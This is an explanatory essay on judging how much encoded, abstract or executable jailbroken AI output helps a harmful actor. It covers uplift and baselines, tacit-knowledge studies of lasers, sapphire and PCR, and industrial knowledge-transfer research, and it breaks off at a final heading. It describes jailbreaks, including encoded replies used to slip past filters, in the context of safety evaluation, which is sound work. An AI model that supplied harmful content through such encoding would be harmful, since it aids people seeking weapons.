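# When Encoded or Abstract AI Output Gives Real Help to a Harmful Actor

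## What counts as uplift, and what is formally encoded output?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language from very large amounts of text. Some of what it has learned could help a person do serious harm, so developers add safeguards: they train the model to decline certain requests, use filters to block dangerous text, and monitor for misuse. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people use jailbreaks to obtain material such as instructions for building weapons.

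Some jailbroken answers do not look like instructions. The model may reply in a code, in symbols, or with an outline that leaves the details blank. The usual measurements reveal little about how much such a reply helps anyone, because many of them are based on non-refusal, meaning any response in which the model does not decline, whether or not the content is correct or useful. The standard figure in jailbreak research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, a model or a simple program) scores the jailbreak as having worked. The threshold for success can be very low: in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the main judge is a keyword search that counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases, is not a block or error message from the provider,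 and is at least ten characters long.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets a higher bar by testing whether the reply violates a written content standard and whether the model's behaviour gets worse once an attack has reworked the request. It also distinguishes between hazards, attacks and risk. A hazard is a source or category of harm, such as violent crime. An attack is the mechanism that brings out the harmful behaviour, and encoding is one of the mechanisms listed. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. A violating answer to an encoded request therefore shows that the attack worked, but its effect on risk depends on what the answer lets somebody do that they could not do before.

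### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of completing a harmful task that is due to the model's output. For an actor *a*:

uplift(*a*) = P(success | baseline and output) − P(success | baseline)

P stands for probability, and whatever follows the vertical bar is what the actor has to work with. The baseline is everything the actor already has: tools, texts, people and other models. Dividing the same two probabilities gives the risk ratio:

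risk ratio(*a*) = P(success | baseline and output) ÷ P(success | baseline)

This invented example uses a harmless task in place of a harmful one. The task is to knit a particular lace shawl within a month, and the output is a correct and complete pattern for the shawl.

| Person (invented) | Chance at baseline | Chance with the output | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knitter, new to this shawl | 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3 |
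| Expert knitter who owns the pattern | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Occasional knitter | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |
| Person who has never held needles | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

The text is the same in every row. It doesn't help the knitter who already owns the pattern or the person who has never knitted and cannot use it. Reading the pattern more closely would not reveal whether someone already has it or is able to use it.

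The two measures also rank people differently. The expert new to the shawl gains most by difference, while the occasional knitter gains most by ratio. Uplift equals the baseline chance multiplied by (risk ratio − 1), so tripling the chance adds only two in a million for someone who starts at one in a million, but 60 percentage points for someone who starts at 30%. The difference is usually the better guide to danger, because multiplying it by the damage a success would do gives the added expected harm. An uplift of five percentage points can therefore matter a great deal if the damage would be enormous.

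Researchers use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the ratio "efficacy uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found wider disagreement. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the word to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The same paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, though the formula above allows a negative value, and a wrong answer can produce one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), invented details about the laboratory's equipment substantially confused volunteers who had AI help.

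Uplift is specific to an actor, but a trial normally reports an average over its participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect can be near zero even when some subgroups gain or lose a lot. If a trial included one expert from the first row of the table and 99 people who have never held needles, the average uplift would be 0.6 points. Few trials could detect an effect that small, and all of it would come from the expert.

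The number of people who try also matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models cyberattacks in which AI draws less skilled newcomers towards the hardest intrusions. Most of these newcomers fail, and at a higher rate than established attackers, but their attempts still add harm. In a hypothetical case, 100 attempts with a 10% success rate yield ten successes, and 50 more attempts at 4% add two, even though the overall rate falls to 8%. The definition of uplift covers this effect if "success" means both trying and succeeding, because a person who would never have tried without AI has a baseline chance of zero, but a trial that assigns everyone the task won't measure it.

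Much of the disagreement about particular cases comes down to the choice of baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging models by marginal risk, the additional risk relative to existing technologies or some other stated reference point. It asks analysts to name the malicious actors and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state-backed group start from different places. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that already exists. But the reference points vary:

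- *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from actors who make little or no use of AI.
- In the bioweapons-planning trials that Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes, the control group had only basic internet resources.
- SB 53, California's 2025 legislation on the most powerful AI models, leaves out of its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the wording.
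- For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic treats the search for a software flaw as "high-uplift" only if other widely available models cannot easily find that flaw.

So an answer that every rival chatbot would give, but no website does, falls outside the Californian exclusion and would probably count for little under Anthropic's rule. Leaving other models out of the baseline overstates what one more model adds today. Including them all can put every model's uplift at zero, since some other model would have given the same help, even when the models together have made the task much easier. The baseline needs to be the actor's real situation, other models included, when measuring what one jailbreak added, and a situation without AI when measuring the effect of AI as a whole.

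Baselines also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software flaw from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have given attackers a serious gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero.

None of this settles how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without defining "material".

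### Encoded, abstract and executable output

Knitting also has harmless examples of the three kinds of formal output. Encoded output contains the full content in a code or notation that the reader must translate back. One example is a lace chart, a grid of symbols that each stand for a stitch, with a key at the side. Abstract output leaves out details that the reader must supply, as in "a triangular shawl, worked from the top, with a repeating leaf motif". Executable output is something a machine can run, such as the file that drives a computer-controlled knitting machine.

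Encoding and abstraction can look equally cryptic, but only encoding can be reversed. If *x* is the full set of instructions, a reversible code is a function *c* with an inverse *d*, so that *d*(*c*(*x*)) = *x* for every *x*. Anyone who has *d* can recover the full instructions. An abstraction is a function *f* that maps many different instructions to the same outline, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) even though *x* and *y* differ. No one can tell from the outline alone whether the writer had *x* or *y* in mind. If an outline for a shawl leaves five choices open, with four options for each, then 4⁵ = 1,024 different shawls fit it. A capable reader may still fill in the missing details, but those details come from the reader's own knowledge, another source or trial and error, not from the output.

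An evaluator should therefore treat a correctly encoded answer much like the same answer in plain words, allowing for the effort of translating it and any errors in translation. US arms-export law shows when encoding protects content. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the ability to access unclassified technical data in encrypted form does not count as a release of the data if certain conditions are met. The encryption must be strong and run from sender to intended recipient, no third party may be given the means of decryption, and the data must be kept out of certain prohibited countries. The encryption protects the data because outsiders lack the key. A person who asks a model to answer in a code normally knows the code, so the encoding may hide the content from a filter but is unlikely to hide it from the user.

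The same regulations offer a rough parallel for abstraction. Their definition of controlled technical data, also in the eCFR, excludes general scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of what a system is. But a general description that falls outside the legal definition may still save an expert months by pointing to the approach that works.

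Real answers mix these kinds of output. If a model writes an outline in symbols, a perfect translation gives back only an outline. A formula can specify one quantity exactly and leave everything else unspecified. Unlike the other kinds, executable output moves part of the work from the person to the machine, which matters most when the whole task takes place on computers. The knitting file is useless to someone who lacks the machine or the yarn, and even if it runs, it may not produce the right shawl.

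### From a non-refusal to harm

Several conditions lie between a non-refusal and a harmful act that the model's output made more likely. Different evidence bears on each.

1. The content can be recovered. Plain text meets this at once. Encoded output meets it if the actor can translate the code and the model wrote it without too many errors; abstract output yields only what it contains. The natural test is to have someone who has not seen a plain version translate the output, and then to compare the result with a reference.

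2. The content is correct. For a procedure this includes the order of the steps. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the case of a software setup that runs commands before installing the packages they depend on: each step looks reasonable and the whole fails. Step-by-step checks against reliable sources bear on this condition, and so do questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless subjects such as mathematics, because grading a dangerous answer takes expertise, and measured how much accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

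3. The content is specific enough to act on. The evidence here is mostly grading by experts or by models with a scoring guide. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score how specific and how convincing an answer is, and a non-refusal that is neither gets zero. A convincing answer can still be false, so a high score supports this condition better than it supports correctness.

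4. This actor can carry it out. That takes materials, time, persistence and often tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually learn by practice or from one another. Trials in which people perform the physical task are the most direct evidence, and the history of weapons programmes adds cases no trial could stage. Written plans are weaker evidence. In the planning trials that Anthropic ran, experts graded what participants had drafted in up to two days, and the company itself calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge and access to materials.

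5. The help goes beyond the baseline. A control group with the same resources minus the model tests this, as does a search for the same content elsewhere. Without one or the other, a correct, detailed and usable answer may be a copy of something the actor already had.

A keyword count of non-refusals tests none of these. It is still useful to developers repairing their safeguards because, as Wu and colleagues note, a non-refusal can be a policy failure even when the answer is wrong.

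An evaluator also can't estimate the five conditions separately and multiply them, because they depend on one another through the reader's skill. An error that stops a beginner may delay an expert by only ten minutes, and a gap that makes an outline useless to one person can be filled by another without noticing. The actor can also ask again, or take the parts that worked to a different model. One garbled reply is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the evaluator needs to estimate what this actor could do with everything the jailbreak produced.

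## What can written instructions not carry?

A person can have correct, detailed instructions and still fail at a task, often because they lack tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan for it, "we can know more than we can tell", from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that someone can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or even with a completely wrong theory of it. He explained that a cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and only relies on the many small movements that make it up. Attending to those movements spoils the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Recognising a face works in a similar way. British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness,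 but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

People teach skills all the time, but Polanyi argued that teaching depends on the pupil's own effort to make the instructions work. A pupil who succeeds has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". Polanyi also argued that every explicit statement requires some tacit understanding from the reader. That may be true, but it is too general to help with judging a dangerous text, because even instructions for making toast require some tacit understanding. The judgment should depend on how much the text leaves a particular reader to work out for a particular task.

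### The laser builders

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for that gap in working laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

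Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a more detailed journal article followed in June. About thirteen papers a quarter then cited that article, and preprints and internal reports also circulated. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody went to work at the other laboratory for a time.

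Some of what these contacts supplied was information that people had held back. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Other gaps arose because the successful builders did not know which details mattered, not because they were keeping secrets. One experienced scientist realised that another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. The equations did not show that rougher work would do. One laboratory could not achieve that precision, and Collins estimated that it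 lost perhaps six months and £2,000 unnecessarily. Another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had made one work with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. A language model is similar to the failed go-between in that it can describe a procedure it has never carried out. But two anecdotes are weak evidence, and a model, unlike the go-between, can draw on the written experience of many builders and answer a user's questions for months.

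The study has other limits, several of which Collins pointed out himself. The field was new, so nobody had picked up the relevant skills during training. He accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A much fuller article had also just appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, but had begun by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would work. He also did not report how many people had tried from text alone or for how long. His interviews show that contact was the normal way to learn, but not how likely people were to succeed without it.

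### The sapphire measurements

Decades later, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, described a case in which even personal contact took a year to work. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away; a bell that rings a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors to detect gravitational waves. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups elsewhere, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could not get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

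In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group worked for three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, tried 20 ways of hanging it and reached a Q of only 20 million. Checkhov then looked through the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had said. He returned in 1999 with another one, and in June, after a week of work, the two sides measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

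The experimenters hang the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time how long the ringing takes to fade. Energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, so a small fault gives a falsely low result. Some of what Checkhov taught could be written in a sentence. He used fine silk thread where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He also spent half as long pumping out the air before trial runs, which left time for more of them.

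Other points were already in print, but readers had not picked them up. The Russians' own book mentioned the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic. The book had no way to convey how much grease to use or how much care to take with the clamp. One Glasgow experimenter judged the grease by the band it left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that this worked only with some people's skin.

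The leader of the Glasgow team said they mainly learned patience. They would once have accepted a figure after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov kept making tiny changes for days. The visits also convinced them that the Russian results were real, which gave them a reason to continue through months of failure. Collins thought better writing could convey some of this, and suggested that papers report how hard an experiment was. In his made-up example, a team needs 165 runs of about a day each before its first success, but later needs only about seven two-hour runs. A newcomer who read those figures would still lack the skill, but would know not to give up in the first month.

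Contact may not have been strictly necessary here either. Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire.

### Which kinds could a text supply?

These cases mix several kinds of missing knowledge. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three of them:

| Kind | Why it is not on the page | Example | Could a text supply it? |
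|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Somebody is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise that the reader needs it | Roughly shaped electrodes will work | Yes, a piece at a time |
| Somatic | It is a skill of the body | Balancing on a bicycle | A text could describe it, but the reader would still have to practise |
| Collective | It belongs to a society, and people absorb it by taking part | Cycling in traffic | Not as far as Collins could foresee |

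Work on biological weapons, including Revill and Jefferson's paper on tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime, uses a slightly different division. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak summarise its categories as weak, somatic and communal in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down, or already has, but that is hard to find. It overlaps heavily with Collins's relational kind. Communal knowledge sits in a group whose members coordinate their expertise. It is narrower than Collins's collective knowledge, which covers what it takes to be a competent member of a society and which nobody can write down in full. Jia and colleagues note that some communal knowledge may really be weak or somatic. A team could in principle write down who does what and why.

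A language model can help most with relational knowledge. If one builder has written that banister rail works, a model may be able to pass that on to somebody who would never have found the remark. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins says that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was of this kind. That concession weakens the 1974 study as evidence for a permanent barrier, since a better text could have included much of what was missing.

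Written instructions can include only what somebody has noticed, though. Early laser builders copied designs with a short electrical lead, which helped, but they did not necessarily know that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether something nobody knew counts as knowledge. The objection seems right, but it makes little difference to someone trying to build the laser, because a written description might well leave out the short lead that a close copy would include.

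Somatic knowledge raises a different problem, because a complete description can exist and still be useless to the person reading it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reproduces a rule that Polanyi gave for staying upright on a bicycle:

*r* ∝ *v*² ÷ *α*

A cyclist who is tipping over by an angle *α* while moving at speed *v* should steer into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*² divided by *α*. No one can ride by working this out, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. The rule could therefore be valuable in a program even though it doesn't help a human rider, which is a good reason to judge executable output separately. Written instructions can describe what a person should practise and what a good result looks like. This may greatly shorten the practice without replacing it. Other media may convey more than text, and Revill and Jefferson argue that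 information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

Collins saw no way to spell out collective knowledge, but it may be a less serious obstacle than it sounds, because most people who attempt a technical task already have much of what they need. In the sapphire case, Collins found no sign that this sort of knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both teams already shared the broad language of science. A complete outsider might lack more of it, including a sense of what counts as good enough, which Collins illustrates with a master baker judging whether a loaf is acceptable. He also counted the rules of language as collective knowledge, and language models have since learned much of this from text, so machines may be able to absorb more of this category than his scheme suggests. It doesn't follow that a model can pass it on to a beginner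 in writing.

Translating an encoded answer fills none of these gaps, because it gives back only a written procedure.

### How PCR became routine

The skill a technique requires can also decrease over time. Laboratories now constantly use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, but it was once difficult. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, each laboratory at first had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. The National Library of Medicine's *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* describes the early version as a manual process that used water baths and an enzyme that was unstable at high temperatures. Heat-stable enzymes and computer-controlled machines then made it a standard technique. A newcomer today needs training on the laboratory's machine, which is much easier to get than the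 skill those early technicians had.

The sociologists Michael Lynch and Kathleen Jordan studied this change as it happened. Their grant record on Grantome describes companies packaging PCR as an easy-to-use "black box" for medical, forensic and research laboratories.

Collins lists four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People meet, and things that were obvious only to some become obvious to others. Scientists come to understand the procedure better and can put more of it into words. A skill that nobody can explain spreads from person to person until it is common. Somebody builds equipment that does the difficult part. Equipment did much to make PCR routine, so the written instructions did not have to capture everything the gifted technicians knew.

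This matters for uplift because, as equipment takes over the manual work, missing information can become the main obstacle. The person in the knitting example who had never held needles might gain a lot from the pattern if a machine did the knitting. A model's answer could then add more than it would have ten years earlier, or less if the machine comes with a good manual. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues, against Collins, that a robot that can ride a bicycle does not change what a human rider knows. The robot changes what a person can do only if that person has it, so an evaluator needs to know what equipment this actor could get.

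People disagree about how far biology as a whole has followed PCR. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that debates about misuse often overlook tacit knowledge. It suggests that admitting the importance of such knowledge could seem to undermine claims that synthetic biology is revolutionary.

### The objection from SecureBio

Some writers treat the lack of laboratory skill as a major protection against misuse. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, for example, argues that such skill comes from hands-on mentorship and that no amount of reading replaces it. Jia and colleagues, who draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think this is a dangerous thing to rely on. They say that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a fault that nobody has seen before, and that lumping these together makes the barrier look much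 higher than it is. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

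An expert's judgment may take ten years to develop, but the lack of it doesn't prevent harm if the task can succeed without it. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, for which training material is easy to find, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that many people can acquire these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter a yearly biological engineering competition, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

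This is a strong argument, and some of the sociologists' own evidence supports it. The banister rail task needed much less skill than the experts supposed. Both of Collins's main studies concern new or exceptionally delicate work, where tacit knowledge should matter most. Dennis, whose article draws on Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons, thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop altogether. How much a delay lowers the chance of success depends on whether the actor can wait.

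The sociologists can answer the figures on degrees and competitions, because a degree usually comes with the teachers, equipment and colleagues that they say a text can't replace. The figures show that many people can learn these skills, but they are much weaker evidence of how many could learn them alone from written advice. The homegrown bacteria are more relevant, but the public hears about successes like these more often than failures. Jia and colleagues' one explicit estimate for unsupervised work is a matter of weeks, and it covers only the manual techniques.

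Collins's cases also suggest that a beginner may not know which skills a task requires. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes worked hard for precision it did not need. The Glasgow group didn't know that its problem was stopping too soon. A list of skills ranked by difficulty is most useful to someone who can already tell which one is missing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises a related problem in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which is that a novice cannot tell whether advice from AI is correct.

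The disagreement is largely about whether someone can follow a written procedure exactly as it stands. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that users must always adapt it to their own equipment, surroundings and expertise. Adaptation is in the "months to years" row of SecureBio's table, so if she is right, the short learning times cover only part of the job. If a procedure is robust enough to work almost anywhere, those times may cover most of it. She also objects to assessments that stop at the first stage of a weapon's development, because later stages require other skills. She and Jia and colleagues could both be right about their own case, since she is considering a complete weapons programme and they are considering the simplest harmful outcome.

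The laser and sapphire studies are not enough to decide between them. Neither followed beginners attempting a mature, widely taught procedure, and neither included an adviser who was available at any hour and had absorbed much of the published literature. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a paper by researchers who study science, finds existing ideas of tacit knowledge insufficient for assessing the threat or designing policies against it. An evaluator can use the categories to decide what to look for in a task, but estimating how long a beginner would need and how likely they would be to succeed requires trials with beginners, such as the 2025 one in a real biological laboratory.

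## What must a recipient already know to use codified knowledge?

Companies often transfer the ability to make a product from one factory to another by sending drawings, manuals and usually some engineers. Economists have studied how much work these transfers take and what makes them harder. Their samples are larger than the handful of laboratories Collins visited to study lasers, and most of the know-how is ordinary industrial practice, so their research is a better guide to how much depends on the people who receive the documents.

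Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured this difficulty by the cost of the resources companies used to get a manufacturing technology working at a plant in another country. Several economists had assumed that know-how, once it existed, cost nothing extra to pass on. Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, report that Teece's figures ranged from 2% to 59% of total costs across 27 projects. They attribute these costs to the effort of writing down and teaching complex knowledge, which grows when the recipient is less capable. Costs fell each time a company repeated a transfer, and they were lower for recipients with more experience. Teece's figures covered only successful transfers, so they don't show how often a recipient fails altogether.

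### Documents, teaching and speed

Experience is only an indirect sign of how hard something is to pass on, so Kogut and Zander, in an article first published in 1993, tried to measure the know-how itself. They started from a list of 100 major Swedish innovations, found engineers who knew the history of 44 of them, all from after 1960, and got questionnaires back for 35. The engineers rated how far documents such as blueprints and step-by-step recipes covered the manufacturing know-how (codifiability), how easily new workers could learn it (teachability), and how complex it was.

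Companies had moved the manufacture of these products abroad 82 times. Half of the transfers went to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to joint ventures, licensees and other outside partners. Well-documented and easily taught know-how was more likely to go to an outsider. Kogut and Zander's coefficients imply that a process one standard deviation better documented than average had about half the odds of staying in-house that an average process had. Teachability had an effect of similar size, while more complex processes were more likely to stay in-house.

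The choice of partner measures difficulty only indirectly. The questionnaire also showed almost no correlation between codifiability and teachability. Some thoroughly documented processes were hard to teach, while others with little documentation were easy to teach. If that holds more widely, the amount of detail in a text is a poor guide to how easily a newcomer will learn from it.

Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, used the same questionnaire data to study how soon a company transferred the manufacture of a new product to another country and how soon competitors imitated the product. Codifiability and teachability both had a significant effect on the speed of transfer. Know-how that was hard to write down or teach took longer to transfer.

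How long rivals took to copy an innovation depended on how common knowledge of the manufacturing processes was among competitors, and on whether the innovator kept improving the product or the way it made it. The two researchers had expected know-how that is easy to communicate inside a company to be easier for rivals to copy too, which would leave companies with a dilemma. Their results did not support this, and they do not list codifiability or teachability among the determinants of imitation time.

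Good documents may still help outsiders. A company's manuals normally stay inside the company, so a rival has to work from the finished product, public information and what it already knows. The study did not test what a rival could do with the manual in hand, which is the closer parallel to a jailbroken answer. It also covered at most a few dozen innovations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The finding about common knowledge is more useful here because it suggests that what competitors already knew mattered even when nobody was trying to teach them.

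### The codebook

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer one explanation for why the same document helps some readers and not others. They thought economists were using "tacit" for almost anything that was not obviously written down, including a good deal that somebody had already written down.

Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes a codebook as an "authorized dictionary", a set of terms and rules that a group accepts and uses to interpret its documents. A knitting pattern, for example, assumes that the reader knows the standard abbreviations and what normal tension feels like. The same page can therefore be codified knowledge for one person, tacit for another and meaningless to a third.

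Cowan and colleagues paid particular attention to what they called the displaced codebook. A research group may have used the same textbooks and methods for so long that members only consult them to settle a dispute or when somebody's memory fails. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) describes an outsider who hears the group's unfamiliar jargon, sees no manual and wrongly concludes that the group relies on tacit knowledge. Kimble reports that Cowan and colleagues believed many studies showing the crucial role of tacit knowledge had made this mistake by relying on an "overly casual observational test".

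If they are right, a determined person could overcome some of the apparent barrier by reading. A language model makes this easier because it can explain a term as soon as the reader gets stuck, which the technical documents in the industrial studies could not do. Much of a field's codebook is also ordinary teaching material, so asking about it may not trigger safeguards against dangerous requests.

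Paul Duguid, a critic of the codebook argument, pointed out that a codebook needs interpreting too. As Kimble summarises the objection, a text that anyone can use must either contain everything needed to interpret it or refer the reader to a codebook. A codebook that explains itself is circular. If it relies on another codebook, that one needs explaining too, and so on. The key to a lace chart might translate a symbol as "knit two together", which only helps someone who knows what a knit stitch is. A beginner's book can describe the stitch, but it must then either explain how to hold the yarn or assume the reader already knows.

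Duguid is right that no text can supply all the knowledge needed to use it. In practice, though, the chain of explanations stops once it reaches something the reader already understands, and readers differ widely in what they already know. A trained reader may need only one definition where a beginner needs a whole course.

A codebook can also leave out important knowledge. Kimble writes that when Xerox first tried to record its employees' knowledge, it focused on how the company thought the work should be done and overlooked what people had learned in practice, which later proved vital. A model trained mostly on published descriptions may have the same weakness, although people also post a lot of practical advice online.

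The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. *Innovation Policy in a Knowledge-Based Economy* (Cowan and van de Paal, 2000), a study for the European Commission with David and Foray in its expert group, came out in the same year as the codebook paper and described tacit knowledge as central to how new users absorb what others know. Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The “codification debate” revisited*, thought the debate seemed to have reached an impasse and proposed a more precise definition of tacit knowledge to move it forward. The debate mainly lacked data. Bartholomaei noted in 2005 that few people had yet applied the codebook framework to real cases. The codebook argument makes it plausible that written sources could supply more of the missing knowledge than sociologists had supposed, but it doesn't measure how much.

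### Absorptive capacity

A codebook helps a reader understand a document, but the reader also has to judge whether the document is good and then use it. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied innovation in companies, used the term absorptive capacity for a recipient's ability to value, assimilate and apply knowledge from outside. This ability depends largely on what the recipient already knows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised the problem of novices who cannot tell whether advice from AI is correct, which is a difficulty in valuing knowledge.

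*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) is the most detailed test of how much a recipient's prior knowledge matters. It examines why good practices often fail to spread inside a single company. Szulanski had frequently seen one unit perform twice as well as a comparable one, and occasionally ten times as well. Managers usually blamed motivation, saying that departments were jealous of each other or did not want ideas they had not invented.

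Eight companies, including Chevron and Kaiser Permanente, identified 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as procedures for developing software and methods of allocating costs. For each transfer, Szulanski sent a questionnaire each to the unit that had the practice, the unit meant to adopt it and a third party, and 271 came back. Respondents rated nine possible barriers and how difficult the transfer had been at each stage, from the decision to go ahead to routine use.

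Szulanski analysed the answers with canonical correlation, which weighted the measurements of the difficulties and those of the barriers so that the two totals correlated as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure exactly why the practice works (causal ambiguity) | 0.34 |
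| Contact between the two units is laborious and distant | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| The recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The three largest weights all concern knowledge or access to it, and the managers' favourite explanations rank well below them. The negative figure at the bottom surprised Szulanski, who suggested that units good at keeping to a routine had more to unlearn before they could adopt a new one.

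The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Many respondents skipped questions about the outcome, so the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When Szulanski left those questions out, he could use 142, and the same three barriers still ranked highest, though the order of the others changed. He also warned that the design could not establish causes and that abandoned transfers were hard to find. In addition, each respondent rated both the difficulties and the barriers. Someone who had watched a transfer go badly might well have decided afterwards that the recipient lacked the ability to use the knowledge, which would inflate the weight on absorptive capacity.

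Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that a motivated reader will succeed in using good instructions. The units belonged to the same company and faced few of the legal obstacles or secrets that separate competitors, yet lack of knowledge still seems to have held them back more than lack of motivation.

### What this implies for encoded and abstract answers

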